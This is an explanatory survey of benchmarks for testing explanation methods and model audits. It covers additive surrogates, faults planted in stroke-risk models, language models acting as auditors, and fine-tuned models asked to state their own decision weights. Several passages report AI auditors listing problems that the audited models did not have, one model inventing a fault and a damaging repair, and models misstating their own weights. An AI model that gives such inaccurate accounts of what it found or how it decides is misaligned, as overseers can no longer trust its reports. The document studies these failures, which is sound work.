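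A model can be highly accurate without using every feature in the known function. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network to tell two images apart. One image had a rectangle in the centre and a smaller one near the edge, and the other had a round object in each place. The network classified both images correctly, but when they tested it on the objects separately, it was always right about the edge objects and no better than chance on the central ones. An explanation that gave the central object no weight would therefore have been correct, but it would have failed a test that counted both objects as relevant. This is an extreme case, because with one training image per class the two objects carried the same information, like diabetes and insulin in the hospital file.

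Rahnama recommends the approach of the white-box benchmarks, where any error comes from the explanation, but concedes that a method that passes these benchmarks may still fail on a black-box model.

Zhang and colleagues prefer to set a network's weights by hand, as the XAI-Units benchmark does on a smaller scale. Their main network has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. It counts the pixels of certain colours in an image and outputs the most common colour, so every pixel of those colours matters equally. Integrated gradients passed their test only when the baseline was the image's dark grey background instead of the usual black.

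Trained networks often behave unpredictably on unfamiliar inputs, so Zhang and colleagues also built a version that responds erratically to colours outside the design. Quality measures that alter an input and record the change in output were less accurate on this version. For Sensitivity-N, which is closely related to the faithfulness correlation that did well in Selbæk and Hammer's tests, the rank correlation between its ordering of explanation methods and the true order fell from 0.81 to 0.65. For Insertion, another of these measures, it fell from 0.42 to 0.02. An auditor who judges explanations by querying a model on unusual records also risks ranking them inaccurately.

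A third remedy is to keep the trained network but test explanations against what it learned. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) introduced XAI-Bench, a library that draws inputs from a known distribution, trains a model on them and calculates the trained model's Shapley values. For a neural network trained on a curved additive function, with a correlation of 0.5 between inputs, SHAPR's output had a correlation of 0.93 with these Shapley values, compared with 0.81 for SHAP, 0.71 for LIME and 0.53 for MAPLE.

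SHAPR's lead depends on how the key treats correlated inputs. Liu and colleagues' main definition fills in a withheld input with what the other inputs predict for it, which they warn can credit inputs the model does not use. In the hospital file, where diabetes and insulin always coincide, this definition would split a diabetic patient's 2.4 points equally between the two, although the score ignores insulin. The library also offers a definition that treats withheld inputs as independent of the rest, which gives all 2.4 points to diabetes. Liu and colleagues recommend this definition for questions such as why a model refused a loan, and it is the better one for an audit.

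### One function and two networks

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, dealt with the blame problem by training a good network and a poor one on the same data. If surrogates describe the network and not merely the data, the two should have different surrogates. The function was additive but far from linear:

$$F_1 = 3x_1 + x_2^3 + 2\cos(\pi x_8) + x_8^4 + \max(0,x_7) + \sqrt{2|x_7|} + x_6\log|x_6| + \frac{1}{2+|x_5|} + e^{-2x_4^2} - \pi^{x_3}$$

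Each input was a random number between −1 and 1. Two more inputs, $x_9$ and $x_{10}$, had no effect and served as a negative control. Over 50,000 samples, the output ranged from −6.62 to 8.65. Tan and colleagues fitted two additive surrogates to each network, one built from trees and one from splines (smooth curves).

| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden units | Two layers of 512 | One layer of 8 |
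| Network's RMSE against the function | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Tree surrogate's RMSE against the network | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Spline surrogate's RMSE against the network | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The function's standard deviation is about 2.4, so even the small network has an R squared of about 0.96. Most users would call both networks accurate.

The large network's surrogates had feature shapes close to the true curves, except at some sharp bends, and their shapes for the two noise inputs were nearly flat. The small network's surrogates had the right general shapes but missed the details. These surrogates copied the network's mistakes. The network was 0.48 from the function and the surrogate was 0.14 from the network, so the surrogate must be at least 0.34 from the function.

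The small network was also harder to copy, despite being the simpler model. A surrogate with freely drawn curves should fail to match a network fully only if the fitting is imperfect or the network contains interactions. The true function has no interactions, so the small network had probably learned spurious ones, since eight hidden units are hardly enough to represent eight curves separately. On four of five real datasets, however, the large network was harder to copy, presumably because it had learned interactions present in the data.

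Tan and colleagues also used the feature shapes to predict where each network would be more or less accurate. They picked points where the large network's surrogates departed from the true curves, such as $x_4$, $x_5$ and $x_7$ at zero and $x_6$ at 0.3. The network's RMSE there was 0.17, compared with 0.14 overall. Where the small network's curves matched the true ones, its RMSE was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall. Both differences are in the predicted direction, and they are evidence about the networks themselves, which comparing the curves with the function cannot provide. But the differences are modest, and Tan and colleagues give no margin of error. An auditor could not use this check on a secret score, because choosing the points requires knowing the function.

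The inputs were independent, which made the test much easier. *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, a later version of the paper, explains that even a marginal plot recovers the parts of an additive function when the inputs are independent. A marginal plot shows the average output among records that share a given value of an input, and it fails when inputs are correlated. The $F_1$ experiment therefore does not show that a surrogate can separate the effects of correlated inputs, which the weapon and Chicago tests required.

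### What interactions do to the curves

Tan and colleagues then added three interactions:

$$F_2 = F_1 + x_1x_2 + |x_3|^{2|x_4|} + \sec(x_3x_5x_6)$$

The large network learned this function with an RMSE of 0.21. The surrogates' RMSE against the network rose to 0.35.

The inputs are independent, so the best additive surrogate again follows the partial dependence curves. For $x_2$, the new term is $x_1x_2$. Since $x_1$ is as often negative as positive, the term averages zero at every value of $x_2$, and the curve for $x_2$ stays the same. For $x_4$, the new term is never negative, and its average over $x_3$ is

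$$\int_0^1 u^{2|x_4|}\,du = \frac{1}{2|x_4|+1}$$

This average has a sharp peak of 1 at $x_4 = 0$ and falls to one third at −1 and 1. The curve for $x_4$ drops by 0.86 from the centre to either end in $F_1$ and should drop by 1.53 in $F_2$. The surrogates' curve for $x_4$ changed in this way, while their curve for $x_8$, which has no interactions, did not change.

The RMSE of 0.35 is close to the lowest that any additive surrogate of $F_2$ itself could achieve. After the curves absorb the additive parts, the remainder of $x_1x_2$ has a standard deviation of 0.33, and the remainders of the other two terms bring the total to about 0.345.

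An auditor who saw only the surrogate could easily miss the interaction, because the surrogate's R squared would be about 0.98 and the curve for $x_2$ would look normal. Yet the interaction adds as much as one point to the effect of $x_2$ when $x_1$ is high and subtracts as much as one point when $x_1$ is low. As with the squared court score, the curves also depend on which records the file contains. If it had only records with $x_1$ between 0 and 1, the interaction would average $0.5x_2$, and the curve for $x_2$ would be steeper by that amount.

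### Known changes to real data

Nobody knows the true function behind real data, but a tester can change the data in a known way and check whether the surrogate shows the change. Tan and colleagues did this with 17,000 records of bicycle rentals. They added 1.0 to the label wherever humidity was between 55 and 65, retrained the large network and fitted new surrogates. The new feature shape for humidity had a bump that matched the change in size and position.

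The surrogates showed the bump even though they copied the network poorly. Their RMSE for the original network was 0.92, almost as large as the bump. Errors unrelated to humidity largely cancel out over the many records in each humidity range, so a surrogate can get one input's effect right while fitting individual records badly. If the surrogates had not shown it, the result would have been hard to interpret, because the network might not have learned the bump.

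The second change was to the inputs. Doctors often sort a measurement such as temperature into bands (normal, mild fever and so on) before anyone trains a model on it. Tan and colleagues trained a network on pneumonia records with banded measurements, then gave the surrogates the original continuous values. The surrogates' curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate had steps where the published bands begin and end.

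This design avoids part of the blame problem. Whatever it has learned, a network that receives only a patient's band must give the same output across the whole band if nothing else changes. The tester therefore knows where the steps must be, though not how high they are. The design is also realistic, since a model's owner may well have processed the inputs in ways that the auditor's file does not record.

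A tester with query access can also check a surrogate by running the network itself. FICO's 2018 modelling contest encouraged entrants to make the effects of 16 inputs run in one direction only. Tan and colleagues found that 15 of the surrogate's curves for their network ran in the right direction. The prediction should have fallen with the number of months since a person last opened a credit account, but it rose. To check whether the surrogate was wrong, they varied this input in each record and ran the network again. The network's output rose in 70% of the records. The surrogate's curve matched this general trend but could not show that the other 30% behaved differently.

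### Which additive models recover known curves

Tree and spline surrogates gave almost identical curves for $F_1$. Chang, Tan and colleagues (2020), in *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?*, found much larger differences when additive models learned from outcomes. They took the inputs of six real datasets and replaced the yes-or-no labels with labels from five kinds of additive model they had trained, which gave 30 datasets with known curves. They then fitted eight kinds of additive model to each dataset and measured the average gap between the fitted and true curves.

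Each kind of model did best on data generated by a model of the same kind. Splines recovered smooth curves but missed jumps, while tree-based models sometimes showed jumps where the true curve was smooth. Chang and colleagues therefore rated each model by its worst score across the five data sources. On each dataset, the best of the eight models scored 100 and the worst scored 0.

| Additive model | How it builds its curves | Average worst-case score |
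|---|---|---|
| FLAM | Steps, with a penalty for each jump | 53.8 |
| XGB | Boosted trees, most useful input first | 52.2 |
| EBM | Boosted trees, each input in turn | 38.1 |
| Spline | Smooth curves | 35.1 |
| EBM-BF | Like EBM, but most useful input first | 22.8 |
| Logistic regression | Straight lines | 20.3 |

The scores only compare the models with one another, so 53.8 does not mean that FLAM recovered about half of each curve. The models' ranking varied between datasets. On a small breast cancer dataset, logistic regression came first and EBM scored 0.

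A model's predictive accuracy was a poor indicator of how well it recovered the true curves, especially for splines, which tended to rank higher on accuracy than on recovery. The difference between the two rankings was largest when the true curves had jumps.

A yes-or-no label contains little information about the exact shape of a curve, so the rest of the shape comes from the model's tendency to fit smooth or jagged curves. A surrogate is trained on the score itself, which contains far more detail. This probably explains why the choice between trees and splines hardly mattered for $F_1$, and it suggests that the results of Chang and colleagues are a greater concern for outcome models than for surrogates. *Distill-and-Compare* subtracts one model's curve from the other's. Even if both models use the same algorithm, its tendency may distort the outcome model's curve more than the surrogate's,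 and an auditor could mistake the difference for a bias in the score.

### A sum that transformers do not learn

Sometimes the audited model cannot learn the tester's function. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) showed this for transformers, the networks behind most language models, in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*. They gave each of ten words a weight between −1.5 and 1.5 and set the log-odds of a positive label to the sum of the weights in a text. They generated texts averaging about 15 words, drew a label for each, and trained ordinary fully connected networks and several transformers on them.

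The test texts repeated the word "perfect", which had a weight of 1.5, so the correct output was 1.5 for one "perfect", 3 for two and 6 for four. The fully connected networks came close to these values, and SHAP gave each word a value of about 1.5 at every length. The transformers' output stayed almost constant. For BERT and GPT-2, the SHAP values were too high in short texts and too low in long ones.

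The cause is attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine words. Attention takes a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1, so four identical items give the same result as one. Leemann and colleagues prove that, apart from trivial exceptions, a transformer without information about word positions cannot represent a sum of word weights for texts of all lengths, however many layers it has. The proof does not strictly cover real transformers, which have position information, but the ones in the experiment also failed.

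A tester who compared the SHAP values with the function would wrongly blame SHAP for the mismatch. Suppose a transformer outputs 0 for an empty text and 6 for a word repeated any number of times. The correct Shapley values for that transformer divide the 6 equally among the identical words, which gives 6 for a single word, 1.5 each for four and 0.75 each for eight.

They are still misleading if an auditor reads them as weights. With four repeats, a value of 1.5 suggests that deleting one word would lower the output by 1.5, when in fact nothing would change. Leemann and colleagues therefore propose a surrogate called SLALOM, which has the same form as attention. Each word $i$ gets a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$, and the output is a weighted average of the values:

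$$\text{output} = \sum_i \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}\,v_i$$

Leemann and colleagues tested the SLALOM surrogate by training a transformer on data from a known function of the same form. The fitted surrogate returned values and importances close to the true ones. On real reviews, one version of SLALOM predicted the effect of deleting words with up to 70% less squared error than the next best method. They advise against using SLALOM for models that are linear.

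The proof compares texts of different lengths, so it is relevant to risk scores that add points for each item in a list of varying length, such as a criminal record with one entry per arrest. It does not rule out a transformer learning a points score from a form with a fixed number of entries, such as ten, because the average is then just the sum divided by a constant.

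## Flaws planted in models trained on real patient data

A model trained on real records picks up irregularities that no tester put there, so nobody can write out its full rule. A tester can still be certain of one thing about such a model by training it as usual and then adding a fault to its output. If $f(x)$ is the trained model's log-odds for a patient with inputs $x$, the auditor receives

$$f'(x) = f(x) + \delta(x)$$

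where $\delta$ is the fault. Because the tester adds it after training, it does not raise the blame problem.

The compromise makes scoring harder, because a report that doesn't match the planted fault may be a false alarm or may describe a real fault that nobody knew about. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, faced this problem when testing methods that search for groups of cases on which a model does badly. They built 1,235 test settings from photographs, chest X-rays and brain recordings, and their own method found the known weak group in 36% of them. Because a trained model could also be weak on other groups, they added settings with simulated predictions, whose errors outside the known group were random. This made scoring easy, but these added settings didn't test a trained model.

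### The stroke models and their faults

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, kept the trained models and checked each report against the model itself. They used the International Stroke Trial, which enrolled 19,435 patients in the 1990s. The 11,749 who joined before April 1995 formed the training set, and the 7,686 who joined later formed the test set. The inputs were 25 facts recorded on entry, such as age, blood pressure and neurological deficits.

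Liu and Yang trained models to predict two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months. For each outcome, they trained a logistic regression, an explainable boosting machine (an additive model made of boosted trees, here with up to ten interactions), gradient-boosted trees and a neural network. All eight models had an AUC of about 0.79 on the later patients. Liu and Yang then made three flawed copies of each clean model, one for each kind of fault.

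| Fault | Added to the log-odds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-predicted subgroup | −1.0 for patients who meet two or three conditions | Patients aged 80 or over with one type of stroke |
| Reversed risk factor | $-2\,[f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})]$ | Drowsiness lowers the predicted risk |
| Implausible step | +1.0 or −1.0 above a cut point | Risk jumps above age 69 |

A shift of −1.0 takes a patient with a 50% risk down to 27%. In the second row, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the same patient with the risk factor set to a reference value, which is "absent" for a deficit and the median for age. Adding the fault to $f(x)$ gives

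$$f'(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}}) = -\,[f(x)-f(x_{\text{ref}})]$$

so a factor that used to raise the log-odds by 0.8 now lowers them by 0.8. A program drew the details of each fault at random, within limits. The subgroups, for instance, held between 6% and 13% of the training patients.

### Keeping the auditor blind

GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, audited each of the 32 models three times. Its only tool ran code and returned the audited model's log-odds for any inputs the auditor made up, and the auditor never saw a patient's record. Its task was to produce a surrogate, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. The prompt did not mention planted faults and was the same for a clean model and its flawed copies.

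Liu and Yang set the judging rules before they trained any model, and a program applied them. A reported subgroup counted as a match if its reported shift was −0.5 or lower and its Jaccard index was at least 0.5. This index is the number of patients in both the reported and the planted group, divided by the number in either. A reported step counted if it had the right input, the right sign and a cut point within 10% of the input's range. A reported reversal counted if it named the factor as running in the wrong direction.

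Before the first run, Liu and Yang found that the tool's error message for a failed call showed the layer of code that added the fault. They fixed this leak and made six other changes to the procedure. They later checked all 1,219 calls from the query-only runs and found none that tried to look inside the tool or the model.

Tan and colleagues had no such safeguards in 2018. They knew the right answers and judged their own results. This hardly matters when a surrogate returns weights of exactly 3, 1 and 1, but matters more when someone has to judge by eye whether a curve for the Chicago score is flat.

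### Fidelity and length

| Audited model | R squared, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates | R squared, analyst's surrogates |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 |

GPT-6 Astra did better than the analyst even though it had to make up its own patients, while the analyst fitted a surrogate to each model's outputs for the real training patients. But GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two inputs, while the analyst's had 42 terms and only two interactions. The comparison is therefore partly between a long formula and a short one, and Liu and Yang did not try an analyst's surrogate of similar length.

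The surrogate was probably longer because it couldn't use steps. It could use only straight lines, products and hinges (terms that stay at zero up to some point and then rise in a straight line). Copying a jump of 1.0 above age 69 therefore takes two hinges, one that starts to rise at 69 and another that cancels the rise from 70 onwards. Boosted trees consist of many such jumps. The neural networks were still the hardest to copy, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be.

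A surrogate could have had high fidelity and still missed the planted fault. An AUC of 0.79 suggests that the log-odds have a standard deviation of roughly 1.3. A shift of 1.0 in 6% of patients has a variance of 0.06 × 0.94, about 3% of the total variance. A surrogate that missed this fault but was otherwise perfect would have an R squared of about 0.97, above Liu and Yang's pass mark of 0.95.

### Finding the planted faults

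GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. The three runs on a model always agreed, so they are not independent evidence. For $n$ runs in groups of $m$ with a correlation $\rho$ within groups, the effective number of runs is

$$\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{72}{1+2\times 1} = 24$$

which gives a 95% interval of 80% to 99%.

In 68 of the 69 successful runs, the planted fault was first on the list of reported problems, which luck can hardly explain. The ranking matters because some matches in long lists could be luck. Runs on boosted trees reported about 19 problems each, and most of the problems reported in the study were steps, which could count as matches even if their cut points were somewhat off the true ones.

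All three misses were on the logistic regression for death, in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of visuospatial disorder, a difficulty in judging where things are. They note that this was the smallest reversal, of an average effect of 0.29, compared with 0.44 to 1.75 for the others. But it changed the log-odds of the patients it affected by 0.58 on average, only slightly less than the 0.63 for a reversal of atrial fibrillation that GPT-6 Astra found every time. One missed fault is not enough to establish that size was the reason. This fault may also have been harder to tell from a natural irregularity, because an ordinary regression can produce a mildly wrong sign on one of several overlapping deficits.

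One planted flaw reversed the effect of unconsciousness. All three runs found it, even though it changed the predictions of only about 1% of patients. An auditor who can make up patients can study a rare input as easily as a common one.

An auditor with only a file of scores and an additive surrogate would find the subgroup faults much harder to see. For example, if two unrelated conditions each apply to 30% of patients, and the 9% who have both get a shift of −1.0, the best additive fit lowers the contribution of each condition by 0.3. Patients with both conditions then appear to get a shift of about −0.5, and patients with only one appear to get about −0.2, although their scores have not changed. The auditor would see two slightly weak risk factors instead of one group scored too low. Liu and Yang did not test whether the analyst's surrogates revealed the faults.

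They did write a script to look for the faults, also using only queries, and it found all 24. They had the advantage of knowing the three kinds of fault when they wrote it, and they gave it a list of established risk factors. Even so, an early version found no planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes, and they had to improve it before the first run.

GPT-6 Astra received no list and no search procedure, but its prompt named the three kinds of problem to report. For the logistic regressions, the prompt also included the fact that the model used smooth curves and two interactions, so an abrupt step could not belong there. This clue cannot explain the success on boosted trees, which are full of steps.

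Running several methods on the same test shows how hard the test is. All four kinds of surrogate that Tan and colleagues tried copied the weapon score almost perfectly, so that test could not rank them. The stroke test has a similar problem, because the language model and the script both found nearly all the planted faults. Planting the same faults at a half, a quarter and an eighth of their size would show where each method starts to fail.

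### Reports of problems that the models did not have

The eight clean stroke models are a negative control for a whole audit, while the 37 unused inputs in the weapon test were a negative control for single coefficients. Tan and colleagues had no whole-audit control because they never compared a flawed model with a clean one.

GPT-6 Astra listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 runs on clean models, and it listed more problems on average for clean models (17.3) than for flawed ones (10.0). The first problem listed for a clean model passed Liu and Yang's check in 6 runs, and in 11 runs they could not find that problem in the model. A user who did not know which models were flawed therefore could not rely on the first problem listed.

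To pass the check, a reported subgroup or step had to shift the log-odds by at least 0.25 in the reported direction. A report that an established risk factor had a reversed effect passed if the factor lowered risk on average. Liu and Yang expected at most 10% of reports to fail, but 60% did. They then sorted the failed reports by what the model actually did.

| Kind of report | Checkable | Passed | Present but too small | True of some patients | Not found |
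|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Wrong direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most failures were reports of small steps that the model did contain. Reports of something not found in the model made up 15% of the total. That figure is less reliable than the 60%, because Liu and Yang chose its thresholds after seeing the results. The 15% is more useful for judging whether the auditor reports things that aren't in the model, while the 60% matters more to someone who has to read the whole list.

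Reports that a risk factor had the wrong direction were much less reliable than the average suggests. A report that matched a planted fault passed automatically, and 21 runs found a planted reversal. Those runs account for at least 21 of the 22 reports that passed, so at most one of the other 91 or so passed. An auditor who receives such a report should query the model before believing it, which takes only a few calls.

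None of the script's 45 reports failed the check, but this is weak evidence of its precision, because the script selected them using the same measures as the check, at thresholds at least as strict.

### From the model to later patients

GPT-6 Astra identified 601 unexpected relationships in the clean models, and Liu and Yang tested each on the patients who joined the trial later. Only 11% held in those patients, compared with 6% of randomly chosen pairs of inputs. All 17 well-established relationships held, so the test could detect real ones.

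Among candidates that passed the same check on the training data, 33% of the language model's held, compared with 30% from an ordinary regression search of that data, a difference well within the error. Before that check, the search had the higher rate, with 28% of its 101 candidates holding, but its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. Removing duplicates left the language model with 19 surviving relationships, 16 of which the regression search had also found. The models had learned a good deal of noise from the earlier patients, and an accurate reading of a model includes its noise. The probabilities GPT-6 Astra gave its own relationships only weakly predicted which would hold.

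### Queries and access to the weights

A regulator may have to decide whether to demand a model's weights from its vendor. For the two clean neural networks, GPT-6 Astra's surrogates had a mean R squared of 0.951 with both queries and weights, barely above the 0.947 with queries alone.

A companion study, *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026), examined this more thoroughly. It trained networks of 105 to 38,401 weights on simulated patients with bleeding around the brain. Some networks had nothing planted, but most had one planted relationship, either a threshold in a laboratory value or an interaction between two such values. With a calculation tool, GPT-6 Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 39 runs that had one. In 18 of the runs with the tool, including some on networks with nothing planted, it could only query the network, and its surrogates were as accurate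 as those it wrote with the weights. Without a tool, it read the weights reliably in networks of 353 weights but recovered the interaction in only one of three runs at 3,457 weights.

It raised no false alarm in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted. This seems to contradict the stroke results, but these runs counted a false alarm only when the surrogate effect was at least 0.5 at one of the two places where a relationship might have been planted. In the runs with the tool, each of its lists for these networks still contained three to eight "unexpected" relationships, all of them real but small irregularities in the network.

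Liu and Yang also planted a fault through the training data. They lowered the recorded risk of women farmers over 65 by 3.0 in log-odds, to imitate deaths that go unrecorded when patients are taken home to die. The network learned a shift of only 1.60, so they scored the auditor against that figure. GPT-6 Astra found the group in all six runs with the tool, but it also wrongly reported a group in one of six runs on an unbiased network. A script found the biased group in under a second but put the age boundary at 70 instead of 65.

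Healthy models were harder to audit in a parallel study by Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*. Their small networks screened radiotherapy requests against four written rules, and they planted faults through synthetic training data. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, was given the weights but no tools. It named the broken rule in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy ones without being forced to answer. When forced to answer about another healthy network, it reported a nonexistent fault and proposed a repair that made 2,018 correct decisions wrong.

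Nusrat and Nusrat checked 49 claims across all their audits and found that 4 were false. This is a much lower share than in the stroke study, but the networks were simpler and the written rules defined exactly what counted as a fault. Running the networks against those rules separated every flawed network from every healthy one in 0.4 seconds. Nobody has such rules for a stroke model, so an auditor has to look for faults in other ways.

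### Faults that nobody announces

Liu and Yang acknowledge that their study does not show what a language model finds when the prompt does not name the kinds of fault. Older tests on image classifiers suggest that this matters a great deal.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted faults in the training data, in the model's weights and in the images it later received. In one test they put every bird on a sky background and every dog in front of bamboo. The network then labelled 97% of empty backgrounds as the animal paired with them, which confirmed that it had learned the fault. LIME, SHAP and other methods that highlight the important parts of an image pointed to the background. These methods could not clearly distinguish training images with wrong labels from those with right ones, and several failed a randomisation test on a network's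 upper layers. In a separate study, 54 people mostly judged a model by whether its predictions looked right and paid little attention to the explanations.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) compared faults that users had been warned about with faults they had not. They trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a model as flawed if adding the signal to an image from another class switched its prediction to the class linked to that signal more than 85% of the time, and as clean if this happened less than 10% of the time. They asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, and told only some of them that such signals might exist. Participants who were not warned did not firmly reject the flawed models, whichever explanation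 they saw. Among those who were warned, only the participants using TCAV, a method that measures how far a model depends on a concept the user names, firmly rejected them.

In the same study, highlighting methods often gave false alarms by marking the hospital tag in clean models that ignored it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), which also compares flawed with clean models, offers more hope that some explanation methods can detect signals not known in advance. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) added two artefacts to chest X-rays. An automatic search for subgroups isolated every combination of the two, but an analysis based on one known artefact missed the much larger gaps in accuracy that the other caused.

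*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is the closest forerunner of the stroke audit. It is a benchmark of more than 2,000 functions of known form, which a language model has to describe by choosing inputs and observing outputs. The best agent, built on GPT-4, failed to adequately describe 48% of them. On functions of a single number, its code came close enough to the true function only a third of the time. The agent also sometimes missed a short interval where the testers had corrupted the output, even though the prompt warned that there might be one.

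Language models have improved greatly since then, but the faults in the stroke models were also easier to find. A planted step continued to the end of the input's range and changed the predictions of 24% to 66% of patients, so almost any comparison of low and high values would reveal it. In Schwettmann and colleagues' benchmark, a corrupted interval could be as short as 5 units in a range of 256, and an agent that queried no point inside it would see nothing wrong. A stroke model whose predicted risk jumped only between ages 61 and 63 would more closely match that benchmark.

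## Language models trained to use known weights

The language model in the stroke study was the auditor, but a language model can also be the model being audited, for example when a company uses one to score job applicants. Nobody can write down the weights that such a model gives to factors such as experience or price, but testers can choose some weights themselves, train a model on decisions that follow them, and check whether an auditor's method recovers them.

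### Instilling weights and estimating them again

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, did this with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two OpenAI models from 2024. They made up 100 decision-makers, each with one kind of decision. Macbeth, for instance, was always choosing between two condos. The options for each decision-maker differed on five attributes, such as floor area and ceiling height. The test had five steps:

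1. Draw five random weights between −100 and 100 for each decision-maker.
2. Rescale the attributes, multiply them by the weights, add up the results and pick the option with the higher total.
3. Fine-tune the model on 50 of these choices per decision-maker, without ever showing it the weights.
4. Give the model 50 new choices per decision-maker and estimate the weights it now uses.
5. In separate conversations, ask the model how heavily it weighs each attribute, and average ten answers.

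Step 4 uses a logistic regression. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the two options' values on attribute $i$, the regression fits

$$\text{log-odds of choosing A} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i\,\frac{a_i-b_i}{\max_i-\min_i}$$

This regression is a surrogate for the language model, so the correlation between the instilled and estimated weights is a coefficient test like the one on the weapon score. The correlation between the estimated and stated weights instead tests whether the model's description of its own choices is accurate.

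| Weights compared | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Instilled and estimated | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Estimated and stated | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Estimated and stated by the model before fine-tuning | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Estimated and stated, after training on accurate reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The correlation between instilled and estimated weights can be high only if the training worked and the regression recovered what the model had learned. A low correlation could have meant that either the training or the regression had failed, with no way to tell which from the correlation alone.

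Even perfect learning and a sound regression would not have given a correlation of 1. Choices depend only on the ratios between weights, so a decision-maker with weights of 100 and −50 picks the same options as one with weights of 10 and −5. Fifty choices also don't determine the ratios exactly, which adds error both when the model learns them and when the regression estimates them. If the attributes were spread evenly and independently over their ranges, a rough calculation puts the highest expected correlation a little above 0.9, and the results came fairly close to that.

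Still, a correlation is a much looser standard than the weapon test's exact values of 3, 1 and 1. With correlations of 0.84 to 0.87, the typical error in a single weight is about 30 points on the scale from −100 to 100, even after the best rescaling. This test also had no negative control for the regression, because random weights are almost never zero.

The control for self-report was better. The instilled weights were as likely to favour low ceilings as high ones, so a model could not use common sense to guess them. As expected, the models failed to state the weights before fine-tuning.

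### A good surrogate with a poor self-report

In an October 2026 replication, *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau separated the two correlations more sharply. They trained open Qwen3 models on 100 characters with random weights. They fitted the regression to the probability that the model gave each option, which carries more information than the choice alone, and used only 16 decisions per character.

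After 1,000 training steps, the largest model's estimated weights had a correlation of 0.82 with the instilled weights, but only about 0.25 with the weights it stated. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything. At step 1,000, the model's stated weights would have badly misled an auditor, while the regression would already have given a good estimate of the instilled weights. Two smaller models learned to choose well, but their stated weights ended up negatively correlated with the weights they used, which Atkinson and colleagues cannot explain.

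Models that reported accurately did differ internally from those that reported badly. In the accurate models, the parts of the fine-tuning that mattered for choosing overlapped more with the parts that mattered for reporting. The average similarity was 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the other models. The two groups' scores overlapped, so this measure can't reliably show whether an individual model reports accurately. It also requires access to the weights.

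It is not yet known whether a model that reports accurately is introspecting. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that an accurate report may come from stored self-knowledge rather than from monitoring the decision, and Plunkett and colleagues also take no position. An auditor mainly cares about accuracy, but a stored description could go out of date if later training changed the model's choices.

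### What randomised attributes solve

Most language models that make decisions have no instilled weights to check against, but an auditor who can query such a model can invent the cases it decides. In a conjoint experiment, a design from political science and marketing, the experimenter varies several attributes independently and records the choices or ratings. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) defines the usual result, the average marginal component effect, as the average effect of giving an attribute one value instead of another, across the combinations of the other attributes.

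Independent attributes avoid the problem in the hospital file, where diabetes and insulin always occurred together. The auditor also writes the whole case, so the model can't be using a recorded fact that the auditor lacks. But the model can still infer facts that the case doesn't state. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), the model rated freelancers lower for charging less than the client had offered, and one of its explanations was that a low rate "may indicate limited experience". The coefficient for a low rate therefore includes the effect of anything the model infers from it.

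Hoffmann and colleagues created 10,800 freelancer profiles from every combination of attribute values and paired each with 16 project descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, rated all 172,800 pairs on a ten-point scale of hiring probability. The researchers then regressed the ratings on the attributes. Too little experience lowered the rating by 2.25 points, no track record on the platform by 1.2, and a poor match of skills by 0.7. Female and Arabic-sounding names changed the rating by 0.002 and 0.001 points, respectively, and neither change was statistically significant.

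These coefficients are valid as average effects in the invented population whether or not the model computes a weighted sum. The regression had an R squared of 0.90, against 0.93 for a random forest on its own training data, so a weighted sum describes the ratings well. Repeating a rating changed it in only 2.48% of pairs, so little of the 10% of variance that the regression leaves unexplained can be random noise. Most of it must come from interactions, nonlinear effects or a tendency to give round numbers.

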